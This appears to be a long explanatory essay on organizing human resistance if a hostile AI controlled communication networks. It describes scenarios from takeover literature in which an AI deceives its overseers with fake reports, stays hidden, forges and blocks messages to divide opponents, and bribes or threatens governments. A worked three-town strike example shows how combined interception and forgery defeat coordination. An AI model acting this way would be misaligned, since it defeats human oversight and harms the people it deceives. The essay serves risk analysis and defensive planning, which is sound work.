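# Organizing Human Resistance When a Hostile AI Controls Communication Networks

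## What it means for an AI to control communications

In the study of AI risk, a hostile AI is an AI system, or many copies of one acting together, that works against human control and conceals or defends what it does. Whether people could stop such a system depends in part on whether they could communicate well enough to organize. Most people now communicate by phone and internet, through exchanges and servers that run on software. An AI that had taken over that software would control the channels between the people who wanted to oppose it. They would have to communicate without the networks or risk using them.

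Network control is the power to read, block, alter or forge messages on a communication network. It can be partial. An AI might be able to read every message but block none, or control one country's mobile network but none abroad. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that control in general is not all or nothing, and that it depends on who holds it and at what level. No AI system is known to have controlled an entire national network, though the AI incidents of 2026 have made the idea less remote.

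### The separate powers

An AI that can read messages can learn a plan's date, place and participants. If it can only read them, people can still spread the plan and reach full agreement, but they lose the element of surprise, and members may be arrested because of what the AI has read. The usual defense is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's.

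Encryption of that kind does not hide the metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and where. Metadata can reveal more than people expect. In *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, the sociologist Healy (2013) took a table of 254 people in revolutionary-era Boston and seven organizations, with a 1 wherever a person belonged to an organization and a 0 elsewhere. The analysis used nothing these people had said or written. Multiplying the table by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a 254 by 254 table of how many organizations each pair of people shared, which shows who probably knew whom. Healy then calculated each person's "betweenness", roughly the number of shortest paths between other people that run through that person. Paul Revere, who would carry the warning of British troops in 1775, ranked first with 3,839, and the next man had 2,185.

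Healy's *Following up on Paul Revere* (2013) describes the exercise as an illustration, not serious history, and the method relied on a list of suspects that a historian had already drawn up. An AI looking at a whole country would start with millions of people who belong to ordinary groups such as choirs and football clubs, but it would also have far richer data than seven membership lists. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016) studied crowdsourced phone records and found them easy to tie to named people and to use for sensitive inferences about them. The danger for organizers is that an adversary can find the person who links two groups even if every message stays encrypted.

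Blocking stops a message without revealing anything about it. Iran's government used it against protesters in November 2019. According to Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression*, the government cut mobile data first and then fixed lines, and leaked evidence shows that it delayed reconnecting the country until the protests had ended. Blocking can also target a single person's line or a single message.

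Delay is a milder form of blocking, and harder to notice. If a call to assemble at noon arrives at two o'clock, everyone receives it too late to attend. Because networks are sometimes slow for ordinary reasons, the people affected may never suspect interference.

Altering a message means changing a genuine one in transit, while forging means creating a new one in someone else's name. Forgers can now use deepfakes, which are AI-made audio or video imitating a real person, so a familiar voice on the phone is weaker proof of identity than it once was. Once a group has caught one forgery, its members have reason to doubt genuine messages too.

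The last power is taking over endpoints. An endpoint is the device or person at either end of a channel, where a message is readable even if it was encrypted on the way. An adversary who controls an endpoint can read what it receives and write in its owner's name without breaking the encryption. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) describes how Russian operatives posed as the support service of the messaging app Signal and asked users to paste a recovery key into the chat. With that key they could read old private and group messages and take over the account. A stolen key stayed valid even when the victim opened a new account on the same phone number. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Spyware Targeting Messaging App Users* describes commercial spyware that enters phones through "zero-click" flaws, which require no mistake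 by the owner.

### An adversary that carries every message

Computer scientists have studied a very strong form of network control since the 1980s. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) imagined a saboteur who can obtain any message on the network, start conversations as an ordinary user, and replace one message with another. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) describes the adversary as the network's router, through which every message passes. The Dolev-Yao model is still the standard one, and *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) starts from an attacker who can intercept, block, replay, reorder and inject messages.

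The model gives the adversary the whole network and denies it one thing, which is the ability to break the ciphers. In a public-key system every user has an encryption function that anyone may use and a decryption function that only the owner knows. Write E_B(M) for message M locked so that only B can open it. Dolev and Yao begin with a simple exchange. A sends B the locked message E_B(M), with A's name on the outside as sender, and B confirms by sending M back locked for A. It looks safe, and a saboteur Z defeats it in three moves:

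1. Z intercepts A's message before it reaches B.
2. Z sends the same locked text to B, with Z's name on the outside.
3. B follows the rules and replies to the apparent sender, locking M for Z, who opens it.

Z does this without breaking a cipher. The remedy is to encrypt the sender's name along with the message, as E_B(MA), so that Z cannot change it. Dolev and Yao prove that this version keeps M secret whatever Z does. They also show that wrapping M in a second layer of encryption makes the exchange breakable again, though it sounds like an improvement. So a group on a hostile network needs both good ciphers and well-designed rules for using them, and amateurs are likely to get the rules wrong.

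With good rules for encrypting and signing, messages can stay secret and authentic even when an AI controls the network. An AI that can compose messages only from keys and texts it already has cannot produce a signature that requires someone else's key. It can still replay an old signed message, so each order needs a date or number to keep last month's "stay at home" from being taken as new. Metadata, such as the names of the sender and recipient, is exposed from the start.

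Delivery does not survive at all. Culnane and Schneider (2014), in *A Peered Bulletin Board for Robust Use in Verifiable Voting Systems*, ran into this when they designed an online record of votes for an Australian state election. They could prove safety properties, meaning that certain bad things never happen, such as two conflicting entries both appearing. They could prove no liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, because the adversary may block everything. To show that the record would ever come out, they had to assume that the servers could reach one another. Mathematics can make a forged message recognizable, but it cannot push a genuine one through a cut cable. (Their plan also had the election's organizers print a short digital fingerprint of each day's record in the newspaper, so that nobody could later swap the online version.)

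The guarantees also don't cover captured participants, because the proofs assume that only the owner has the key. An adversary who控制s a participant can produce valid signatures, so a valid signature from that participant is no reason to trust the message. Researchers who want to study captured participants have to add them to the model, as *Modelling Agent-Skipping Attacks in Message Forwarding Protocols* (2022) does with special "Corrupt" rules for participants wholly under the adversary's control.

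Confidence in the ciphers fell in December 2026. *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* (Simons, 2026) reported a warning from the US government, including the National Security Agency, about discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of the internet and banking. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the models are unreleased, and the two companies will keep their methods secret and switch their systems by mid-2027. These companies raised the alarm, but a hostile AI that made the same discovery would have every reason to keep quiet, and its opponents would go on trusting messages that it could read. This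 is a serious flaw in the model's central premise, though weaknesses in some ciphers do not mean that all are weak, and a code word that two people agreed on face to face does not depend on public-key mathematics.

### What a resistance needs messages for

How much each of the AI's powers matters depends on what a resistance is using messages for. To raise the alarm, a resistance has to reach many strangers quickly and be believed. Secrecy doesn't help with this, but forgery is a serious threat because the AI could bury a true warning under a hundred false ones. Finding allies is almost the reverse, because it requires approaching one person in secret. That person may be an informer, and the contact leaves a trace in the metadata even if nobody reads the message.

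Agreeing on a plan takes many messages in both directions, so blocking and delay hurt it most. Setting a time takes very few messages, but everyone must receive the same time and be confident that the others have it too. An order to call off an action is the most fragile message, because it must arrive before the action begins and a forged one can stop an uprising without any loss to the forger.

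Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. They say a group loses control when its members cannot come together to choose goals, or when they act at the wrong time. They have companies and governments in mind, but the description also fits underground movements. They add that people can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI gaining it. A hostile AI could therefore take control away from a resistance movement by keeping its members from agreeing on a day to act, even if it didn't command the movement or understand it very well.

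### Three towns and a strike on Monday

Suppose committees in three towns, Alton, Barrow and Calder, want to call a general strike. Each will strike only if it expects the other two to, because if a town strikes alone, its leaders will be arrested and its strikers fired. Alton proposes Monday. The plan needs two proposals, two replies and two confirmations, six messages in all. At first nobody uses encryption or signatures.

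Suppose the AI only blocks messages, and Alton receives Barrow's yes but hears nothing from Calder. Alton cannot tell whether its proposal was lost, Calder's yes was lost, or Calder is still arguing. If Alton goes ahead, two towns may strike without the third. If it calls the strike off, the cancellation may be lost too. If the AI blocks one message in ten at random, all six messages get through with probability 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. Sending each message three times raises that to more than 99 percent, but only if the losses are random. If the AI cuts Calder's line, no number of repeats will help. Further confirmations don't solve the problem either, because each one needs its own confirmation, and the theory of agreement over unreliable channels shows that this regress never ends. The weakness of blocking, for the AI, is that silence on a line that worked on Thursday alerts Alton to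 a problem, and Alton can then send a cyclist.

If the AI can only read messages, all six arrive and the three towns agree on Monday, but the AI also learns the date. To use that knowledge, it needs police who will act on a tip or employers who will lock the gates on Sunday night. Encryption would hide the date, but not the fact that three committees had suddenly begun writing to one another.

If the AI can only forge messages, it cannot read the plan or block the messages that carry it, so it has to guess what the plan is. Suppose it sends Calder a note in Alton's name saying that the strike is off and to wait for word. Calder now has two contradictory messages in Alton's name, and writing back to ask won't settle the matter because the reply could also be forged. Calder will most likely stay at work on Monday. A signature that the AI cannot copy would solve this problem by showing Calder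 which message came from Alton.

The three powers are much worse together than any one alone. The AI intercepts Alton's proposal, passes it to Barrow unchanged, and gives Calder a version that names Wednesday. It blocks the real replies and sends forged acceptances in their place, so no committee notices the silence that would have revealed the blocking, and each believes the agreement is unanimous. On Monday two towns walk out and Calder goes to work, and nobody had noticed anything wrong in the week before.

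If the committees exchange keys by hand beforehand and use them properly, and the ciphers hold, the AI can no longer read, alter or forge their messages. It can only block or delay them and collect their metadata, and the cyclist is useful again. But if the AI takes over the phone of Calder's secretary, it regains most of its lost abilities and can read everything that Alton and Barrow send to that phone.

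A group can guard against one captured member by using a rule from Culnane and Schneider's voting system. An entry counts only if a threshold t of the n participants sign it, where t is more than two-thirds of n, and the proof requires at least t participants to be honest. Four towns choosing a date would need three signatures. Any two sets of three towns have at least two towns in common, so even if one town is captured, at least one honest town belongs to both sets, and it will not sign for both Monday and Wednesday. With three towns, the threshold is three, so the guarantee does not hold if any town is captured. The rule also needs more messages than a simple proposal does, and the AI can block all of them.

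### Shutting the networks or using them

An AI with these powers would still have to choose between shutting the networks down and leaving them on, as governments have had to. Gohdes (2023), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, writes that a regime under threat can either restrict access to the internet or expand access and monitor it. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that cutting access impedes the opposition but also deprives the state of information about whom to target. Her evidence from the Syrian civil war, summarized in her CPH Tech Policy Brief of May 2024, fits this argument. Repression tended to be highly targeted where the government left the internet on and monitored it, and more of the violence was indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. Digital surveillance mattered less where the regime had its own people on the ground.

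A shutdown is also a public event. *Disconnecting Dissent* cites 2019 work by Rydzak that linked shutdowns in India with more protests and riots, but this is weak evidence that shutdowns provoke people, because governments cut the internet when they already expect trouble. Still, people notice when their phones stop working. If an AI wanted to stay hidden, a general shutdown would raise the alarm that its opponents were struggling to raise, and it might also cut the AI off from its own copies and machines.

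An AI that left the networks running could watch the organizers find one another, drop an occasional message so that the loss looked like a fault, and wait until the night before the strike to send forged messages. People would keep using the networks because they seemed to work. The three towns would have done better with no phones than with phones the AI controlled. This second kind of AI is harder to organize against, at least until people realize what it is doing.

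One view is that an AI with this much power over the networks could prevent resistance by keeping its opponents from ever acting together. Another is that people could still organize by courier, print and word of mouth, as they have against powerful enemies in the past, because the AI would not control these even if it controlled every network.

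## The case that control of the networks would prevent resistance

Those who doubt that people could organize against a hostile AI can draw on three accounts of AI takeover from 2022 and 2023, by Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. All three authors discuss how AIs could coordinate against people, but none explains at length what would stop people from organizing against them. Much of the case about communication is therefore implied.

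### Three accounts of takeover

Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, comes closest to arguing this case outright. In the segment "Can we coordinate against AI?" of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), he mostly discusses why people might not unite. He says an AI that could make a bioweapon capable of killing most of humanity would bargain like a nuclear power, and governments would hesitate to destroy its data centers. It could protect those who surrendered and let the rest die. It could also offer technology to countries that had fallen behind and threaten individual leaders after learning their whereabouts by hacking. The AI could do all of this without interrupting communications.

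Patel objects that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat a far better armed enemy. Shulman replies that in both wars the stronger side could destroy any fixed position, but ethical, legal and reputational limits kept it from easily suppressing local violence. He thinks an AI would be "overwhelmingly strong" at suppressing such violence, because abundant AI labor could review audio and video, and the world already has enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone. He adds an idea from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a device that everyone wears and that an AI can trigger to kill the wearer. Under such a regime, Shulman says, a rebellion "is just not going to work".

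That conclusion rests on large assumptions: the government has surrendered, the AI controls the skies, and it is willing to act openly. By then the AI has won and uses surveillance to keep control. The interview does not show that controlling the networks would let it reach that point. But the microphones in Shulman's scenario also pick up speech, so two people whispering in a kitchen with a phone on the table gain little by staying off the internet. Shulman was less confident about takeover as a whole than about insurgency, and gave takeover a chance of one in four or one in five.

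Earlier in the interview, Patel asks how the AIs would coordinate. Shulman answers that encrypted communication is intrinsically hard to stop, and that AIs could hide messages in web pages or scientific papers. The point about encryption also applies to people, as long as their phones and ciphers are secure, but he doesn't discuss how people would coordinate.

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs wouldn't need to be smarter than people if there were enough of them. It assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computation as the training would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would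 equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to pay for more copies.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment. They set up "fakery" so that a data center seems to work for its owner while working for them. They might also infiltrate computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". That would presumably include telephone exchanges, but Karnofsky doesn't mention them or say how people would communicate. He treats even the AIs' own communication as a detail, suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

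*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a workshop talk by an AI alignment researcher, describes a hypothetical world in which AIs write most code, run critical infrastructure, handle law enforcement and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A single AI that misbehaved there would fail, because the others would oppose it or alert people. Rebellion therefore makes sense for each AI only if it expects the others to join in. There are two stable outcomes. Either every AI behaves because it expects the rest to behave, or they all rebel together. A war could trigger a shift to rebellion by making it harder for people to notice and respond. A few AIs acting strangely could also trigger it, if the rest took this as a sign that people were losing control.

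Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup, and the committees in Alton, Barrow and Calder had the same problem. He implies that people would have to organize while the other side ran the police, the power grid and the data centers. In his closest example to an AI interfering with communication, the AI replaces the program that engineers use to log in to a server remotely, so they can't easily find out what went wrong. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the probability of the outcomes he describes at "tens of percent".

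### The argument in steps

Work from 2025 and 2026 fills some of the gaps. With its help, the full argument goes as follows:

1. Automated analysis lets the AI watch everyone, because it no longer needs human staff to read and listen.
2. Forgery lets it issue orders in other people's names and discredit the real ones.
3. Speed lets it act before its opponents have agreed on what to do.
4. Bargains and bribes turn some of the opposition against the rest.
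5. An AI that is winning has no need to show itself, so most people never learn that there is anything to resist.

The point about staff has the best support. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, separates surveillance, which records where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which records what they said. The internet made mass surveillance easy, but spying still required people to listen to the recordings, which AI can now do. Schneier describes searches that could expose organizers. One finds every pair of phones that moved toward each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. Another looks for a person who gives similar instructions to several people, then traces everyone who received those instructions from them. Where companies or governments have saved the data, these searches can also cover past activity.

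A rough calculation shows how much the staff limit mattered. If a country's 50 million adults each talk within range of a microphone for two hours a day, they produce 100 million hours of speech daily. Listening to all of it would take 12.5 million people working eight-hour shifts, a quarter of the adult population. It would take about 4.2 million AI copies listening at the same speed around the clock, a little over 1 percent of Karnofsky's 300 million. The copies wouldn't have to be highly capable. As Schneier admits, the tools miss things and make mistakes, but so do human listeners.

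Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most explicit recent version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on January 26. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could find "pockets of disloyalty" and stamp them out before they grew. It might even list people who disagreed with the government but had never said so. These abilities, particularly the universal hacking and the detection of unspoken opinions, go well beyond what many copies of a human-level AI could do.

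Amodei writes about human governments that misuse AI, especially autocracies. He says that today they can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. His account of surveillance also applies to an AI acting for itself, but a hostile AI would have to acquire the police and prisons that a government already has.

The three accounts of takeover support the claim about forgery only indirectly. In both Shulman's "Potemkin village" of happy reports and the fakery Karnofsky describes, the AI deceives the people who are supposed to oversee it. Using the same skill on messages between people is a natural extension, but neither of them makes it. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo comes closer. It warns that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control "the information people see", along with armies of robots.

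Most forgery needs much less than superintelligence. A human-level system that can imitate a voice can order a unit to stay in its barracks. Discrediting real orders is easier still, because anyone who dislikes an order can call it fake. Deceiving close colleagues for months would be much harder. Amodei thinks that powerful AIs could essentially brainwash many or most people given months or years with them, whereas Shulman says that people resist persuasion and that propaganda is no "magic weapon". The argument doesn't depend on Amodei being right, since a soldier may obey an order without being persuaded of anything, simply because it seems to come from the right officer.

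The most useful evidence on speed comes from exercises at the research organization RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants, some of them current or former officials, played the senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard that a cyberattack by an unknown culprit had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

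The participants' plans were incompatible because they depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help to lock down the networks quickly if a rogue AI had. An AI that left false clues could therefore gain time even if every message between its opponents arrived intact. Participants in one of the four runs also pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that the government would need some other trusted means of communication. The week's delay was part of the script, so the exercises don't measure how fast a government would work out the truth. But experienced people disagreed about what to do even while they could all still hear one another. An AI could act faster than a committee without exceptional intelligence if it had copies that worked quickly and without rest.

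Shulman gives the fullest account of how an AI could divide its opponents. He cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which small bands of conquistadors won by allying with local groups that hated their rulers. Those groups supplied most of the soldiers, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them afterwards. Patel doubts that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he allows that the AI might pretend to be a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman answers that each government would worry that if it refused the AI's deal, another would accept.

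How much the networks matter depends on the governments' incentives. If each government gains by taking the AI's deal whatever the others do, they can still betray one another however much they talk. If each would refuse as long as the others did, a few honest phone calls might be enough to keep them all refusing, but an AI that controlled the phones could tell every government that its neighbors had already signed. Blackmail and bribery are well within human ability, but the strongest offers and threats in Shulman's account (new technologies, and a plague with a cure for allies) would require scientific ability far beyond that of today's human experts.

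The most important part of the argument may be that an AI that stays hidden doesn't have to defeat a resistance, because nobody starts one. In one of Shulman's scenarios, people go on building factories and robots, believing that all is well, until they give an order to a largely automated army and it doesn't obey. Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to win. Amodei adds that surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any moment when it was obvious what was going on.

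Staying hidden may also be the hardest part. Shulman says that while people still control the servers, AIs plotting a takeover are in an "astonishingly difficult" position. Training pushes them to produce whatever people rate highly, including good plans for suppressing robot rebellions. A very large number of copies would have to keep up the deception without any of them revealing it. Many human-level copies might manage this for a while if nobody looked closely, but hiding from capable investigators for years would probably take more than human-level ability.

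Shulman describes the AI's methods as a portfolio, and an AI that failed at bribery might still succeed through surveillance, so multiplying five probabilities together would not show that the whole argument is unlikely. Some of the methods conflict, though. An AI that hides can't put a lethal device on every citizen, and each forged order that someone checks risks exposing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also warn that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not establish the rest. They point out that a society could keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to mobilize them, while local coordination might survive. The argument that network control would prevent resistance is therefore stronger for a national uprising than for twenty people in one town who already know each other.

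### An AI that still needs workers

The best objection from people who take the danger seriously is that an AI can't run the world without human labor. People have to mine ore, repair power lines and keep chip factories going, and they need to communicate to do these jobs. An AI that cut them off would lose its own supplies, but if it let them communicate for work, they could use the same channels to organize a strike.

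Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this dependence will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current population of AIs. She thinks AIs will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without human labor within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years below 10 percent, and his median guess is fifty years. He points out that the work is spread across the world, so if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, a capable person has to be at that mine. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades.

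The reply is that an AI can leave the channels open and listen to them. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. With the same equipment, the AI would see what they were doing and hear much of what they said. Workers who took every instruction from the AI and reported only to it would have little need to talk to one another, so any unusual conversation would stand out. Lee agrees that an AI could in principle run a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but he hopes the workers wouldn't put up with it.

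An AI that monitors communications can learn of a planned miners' strike, but it still needs the miners to work. It can punish the leaders if it has police or soldiers, but it can't replace tens of millions of workers at once. The unwritten knowledge that Lee describes also gives workers ways to resist without a strike and with very little communication. A technician who knows that a machine needs an odd setting can deliberately use the wrong one, and an AI that lacks this knowledge may not be able to tell sabotage from a mistake.

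An AI's dependence on human workers helps resistance much less if the workers don't know they are working for an AI, because they won't strike to stop it. Shulman says that human supply chains would constrain AIs that revealed themselves early, when their data centers were easy to find and attack. In the scenario he treats as central, the AIs don't reveal themselves, and people build everything the AIs need.

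The workers' leverage would also shrink as robots replaced them. Ajeya Cotra says that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to help it take over. In a separate forum post, she describes a still later stage, when every country relies on an entirely automated military and AIs could easily take over the world.

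## The case that people could still organize without the networks

The case for organizing offline rests on four claims. People share a physical world that the AI sees incompletely, so even an AI that controlled every phone and server would not control a conversation in an open field. Past movements have organized while a hostile government held the post, the telephones and the press. A threat to nearly everyone also gives nearly everyone a motive to join. And much of what a resistance has to do is local and takes few messages, or none. These claims come from different writers, most of whom were writing about broader questions of AI takeover.

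### What the AI cannot see

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a company that uses its newest model to automate AI research. The model secretly copies itself across the internet, and alarmed employees tell the public. The model has not built a smarter successor because it can't be sure that a successor would share its goals. People therefore face many copies of an AI about as clever as they are.

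The post compares this conflict to a lopsided game of chess. White sees only its own pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees the whole board. White learns where Black's stronger pieces are only when they capture something or give check. An AI that has broken into phones and cameras is in Black's position. It doesn't have to guess what people are planning, so it can spend its effort thinking several moves ahead. The post suggests that key decision-makers meet in the secure rooms that governments use for classified conversations, so that the AI can't hear their plan and has to prepare for several.

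That helps a cabinet more than it helps the strike committees of Alton, Barrow and Calder, whose members would have to leave their phones at home and talk on a walk. A camera might still record who went, but the AI would find it harder to learn what they said. A single software flaw may give it access to every phone of the same model, but to learn what three people said in a field, it needs help from one of them, who may refuse, lie, or warn the others.

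RAND's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* expresses the hope that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits could delay and expose even a superintelligent agent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* replies that people have already broken many of those safeguards, so nobody should expect them to stop a superintelligence. But it accepts part of the case that people could still organize, agreeing with RAND that an AI can't count on persuading people.

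### A motive to join

In his essay on takeover, Karnofsky observed that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win. He meant this as a warning about AIs, but one reader argued that people facing a takeover would do the same. The reader reasoned that a takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so the defenders would not have the competing interests that divide people in a civil war. The reader didn't think this was a strong objection, though, given humanity's record on global problems.

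If people do switch that quickly, surveillance beforehand is less useful to the AI, because there is little of a movement to find yet. But people need to see the chance at about the same time and believe it, which is difficult.

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Humanity vs AGI will never look like humanity vs AGI*, argues that people wouldn't organize against a hostile AI. A capable AI would always have a harmless explanation for gaining power. It would stay useful to many people and make sure that shutting it down would do visible harm. Anyone who suspected it would worry about overreacting and looking foolish. If the AI became a partisan issue, Ruthenis expects that about half of American politicians would immediately be on its side. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response to early warning signs as "a collective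 shrug". The signs it lists, such as AIs attempting blackmail in laboratory tests, were milder than the incidents of 2026.

Ruthenis's objection is strong against the idea that all of humanity would resist together, but weaker against the idea of a smaller resistance. In a country with 50 million adults, 1 percent is half a million people. Timing is a more serious problem, because an AI that took power openly would remove most of the doubt about its intentions, but by then it might be too entrenched to remove.

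### Action that needs few messages

The strike in three towns took six messages, three for each town other than Alton, so a similar strike in twenty towns would take 57. If the AI blocked one message in ten at random, all 57 would get through only about once in four hundred attempts. A town that can do something useful by itself avoids this problem.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power as the things an AI operating at global scale would depend on. All five have parts in places where people live and work. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power systems keep physical shutdown controls that hackers can't bypass, and that two people have to prove their identity in person before the systems can restart. The staff of a power station could then shut it down without hearing from anyone else.

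How much this achieves depends on what the AI needs from that town. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices, and that a widespread power shutdown would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Shutting down a single station might barely affect the AI while seriously harming people nearby. Local action works better for refusing orders, protecting people and keeping a group together than for defeating an AI that runs in many countries.

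*Non-technical strategies* takes the same idea further by suggesting shared "kill switches". Developers, company leaders, board members and politicians would each have one, and any of them could shut down a company's AI alone. They wouldn't need to agree first, so the AI couldn't stop them by interfering with their messages to one another. However, the post proposes that the switches work remotely, and an AI that controlled the network could block their signals. A switch on the data center's wall would be safer.

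### Buterin's response to AI 2027

A public exchange in July 2025 was about whether people could defend themselves at all in a scenario like *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are.

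His first example is disease. He supposes that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, detecting infections immediately by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The defense wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing.

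Buterin says such defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. It must also not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. The last condition matters most for organizing. Bitcoinist had already quoted him in January 2025 listing "it convinces us to distrust each other" among the ways a takeover could happen.

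To protect people from manipulation, he wants a less centralized information system and AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their users. He mentions a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the phone. He admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult in the time the scenario allows, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers.

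Buterin rejects the pessimism he sees in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which only ships without networked technology survive a cyberattack. He expects software developers to eventually find security flaws before attackers do. The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 give his view some support, since the companies that announced them wanted them fixed. If Buterin is right, an AI would only partially control the networks, and offline channels such as couriers would be a backup.

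Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in this ending nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people couldn't trust their personal AI guards either. Abram Demski adds, in the same discussion, that the defensive technology would all come from AIs, and that the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could build poor versions of whatever might stop it. Tom Davidson thinks this sabotage could be detected, because a company could ask human experts for the fifty best ideas and look for good ones that its AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubts that a few suspicious employees could convince the rest.

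Kokotajlo also distinguishes avoiding a sudden, total defeat from winning the war. Even if France made its power grid and networks proof against hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots built in the United States and China. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that Buterin would run into problems. A reader, shanzson, took up the challenge instead in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, and agrees with Buterin that people may be underestimating the human ability to coordinate and defend themselves.

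Kokotajlo's first objection doesn't apply to offline organizing, because couriers and code words don't depend on solving the alignment problem. The objection about France is harder to answer, because people who communicate perfectly can still lose. Another commenter, Viliam, pointed out that survivors who hid underground for decades wouldn't threaten the AI, since they could never build a rival economy without being noticed. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defenses.

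### Preparing beforehand

A more cautious view is that offline organizing works only if people have already arranged places to meet, standing instructions for what to do if they lose contact, and pre-shared secrets. A pre-shared secret is a key, code word or list that people exchanged safely before they needed it.

*More thoughts on the human-AGI war*, a forum reply to Ruthenis, frames the general idea as a game. People have an unknown number of moves before a hostile AI exists, and those are the only ones they can rely on afterwards. The AI will probably know about all of them, so a plan can't depend on hiding that the plan exists, although it can still use a secret key. Cryptographers design ciphers on the same principle. The post recommends that people make no new moves once the AI exists, because it could trick or threaten them into bad ones. That goes too far for a resistance, which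 would have to respond to surprises.

Research on AI emergencies supports the milder claim. Chin and colleagues argue that people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if they already have systems that can absorb failures and rebuild. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the simple example of rebuilding compromised computers from offline backups. Gruetzemacher suggests in a footnote that, if nobody can reach the people who run critical infrastructure, they may need protocols that default to an emergency shutdown.

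The three towns could use a similar rule. Suppose they agree in March that if the phones fail for two days, each committee will meet at a named hall on Sunday and strike on Monday, unless a courier arrives with a cancellation and the right code word. Twenty towns could follow this rule without sending any of the 57 messages. But an AI that learned of the rule could cut the phones early to bring everyone out before they were ready, or leave the phones on so that the rule never took effect.

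The choice of trigger is therefore crucial. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm would be so damaging. *More thoughts* proposes announcing in advance which acts would be evidence of hostility, such as an AI disabling a particular safeguard. This would reduce the ambiguity Ruthenis describes, provided people could see the act for themselves rather than learn of it through the AI's networks.

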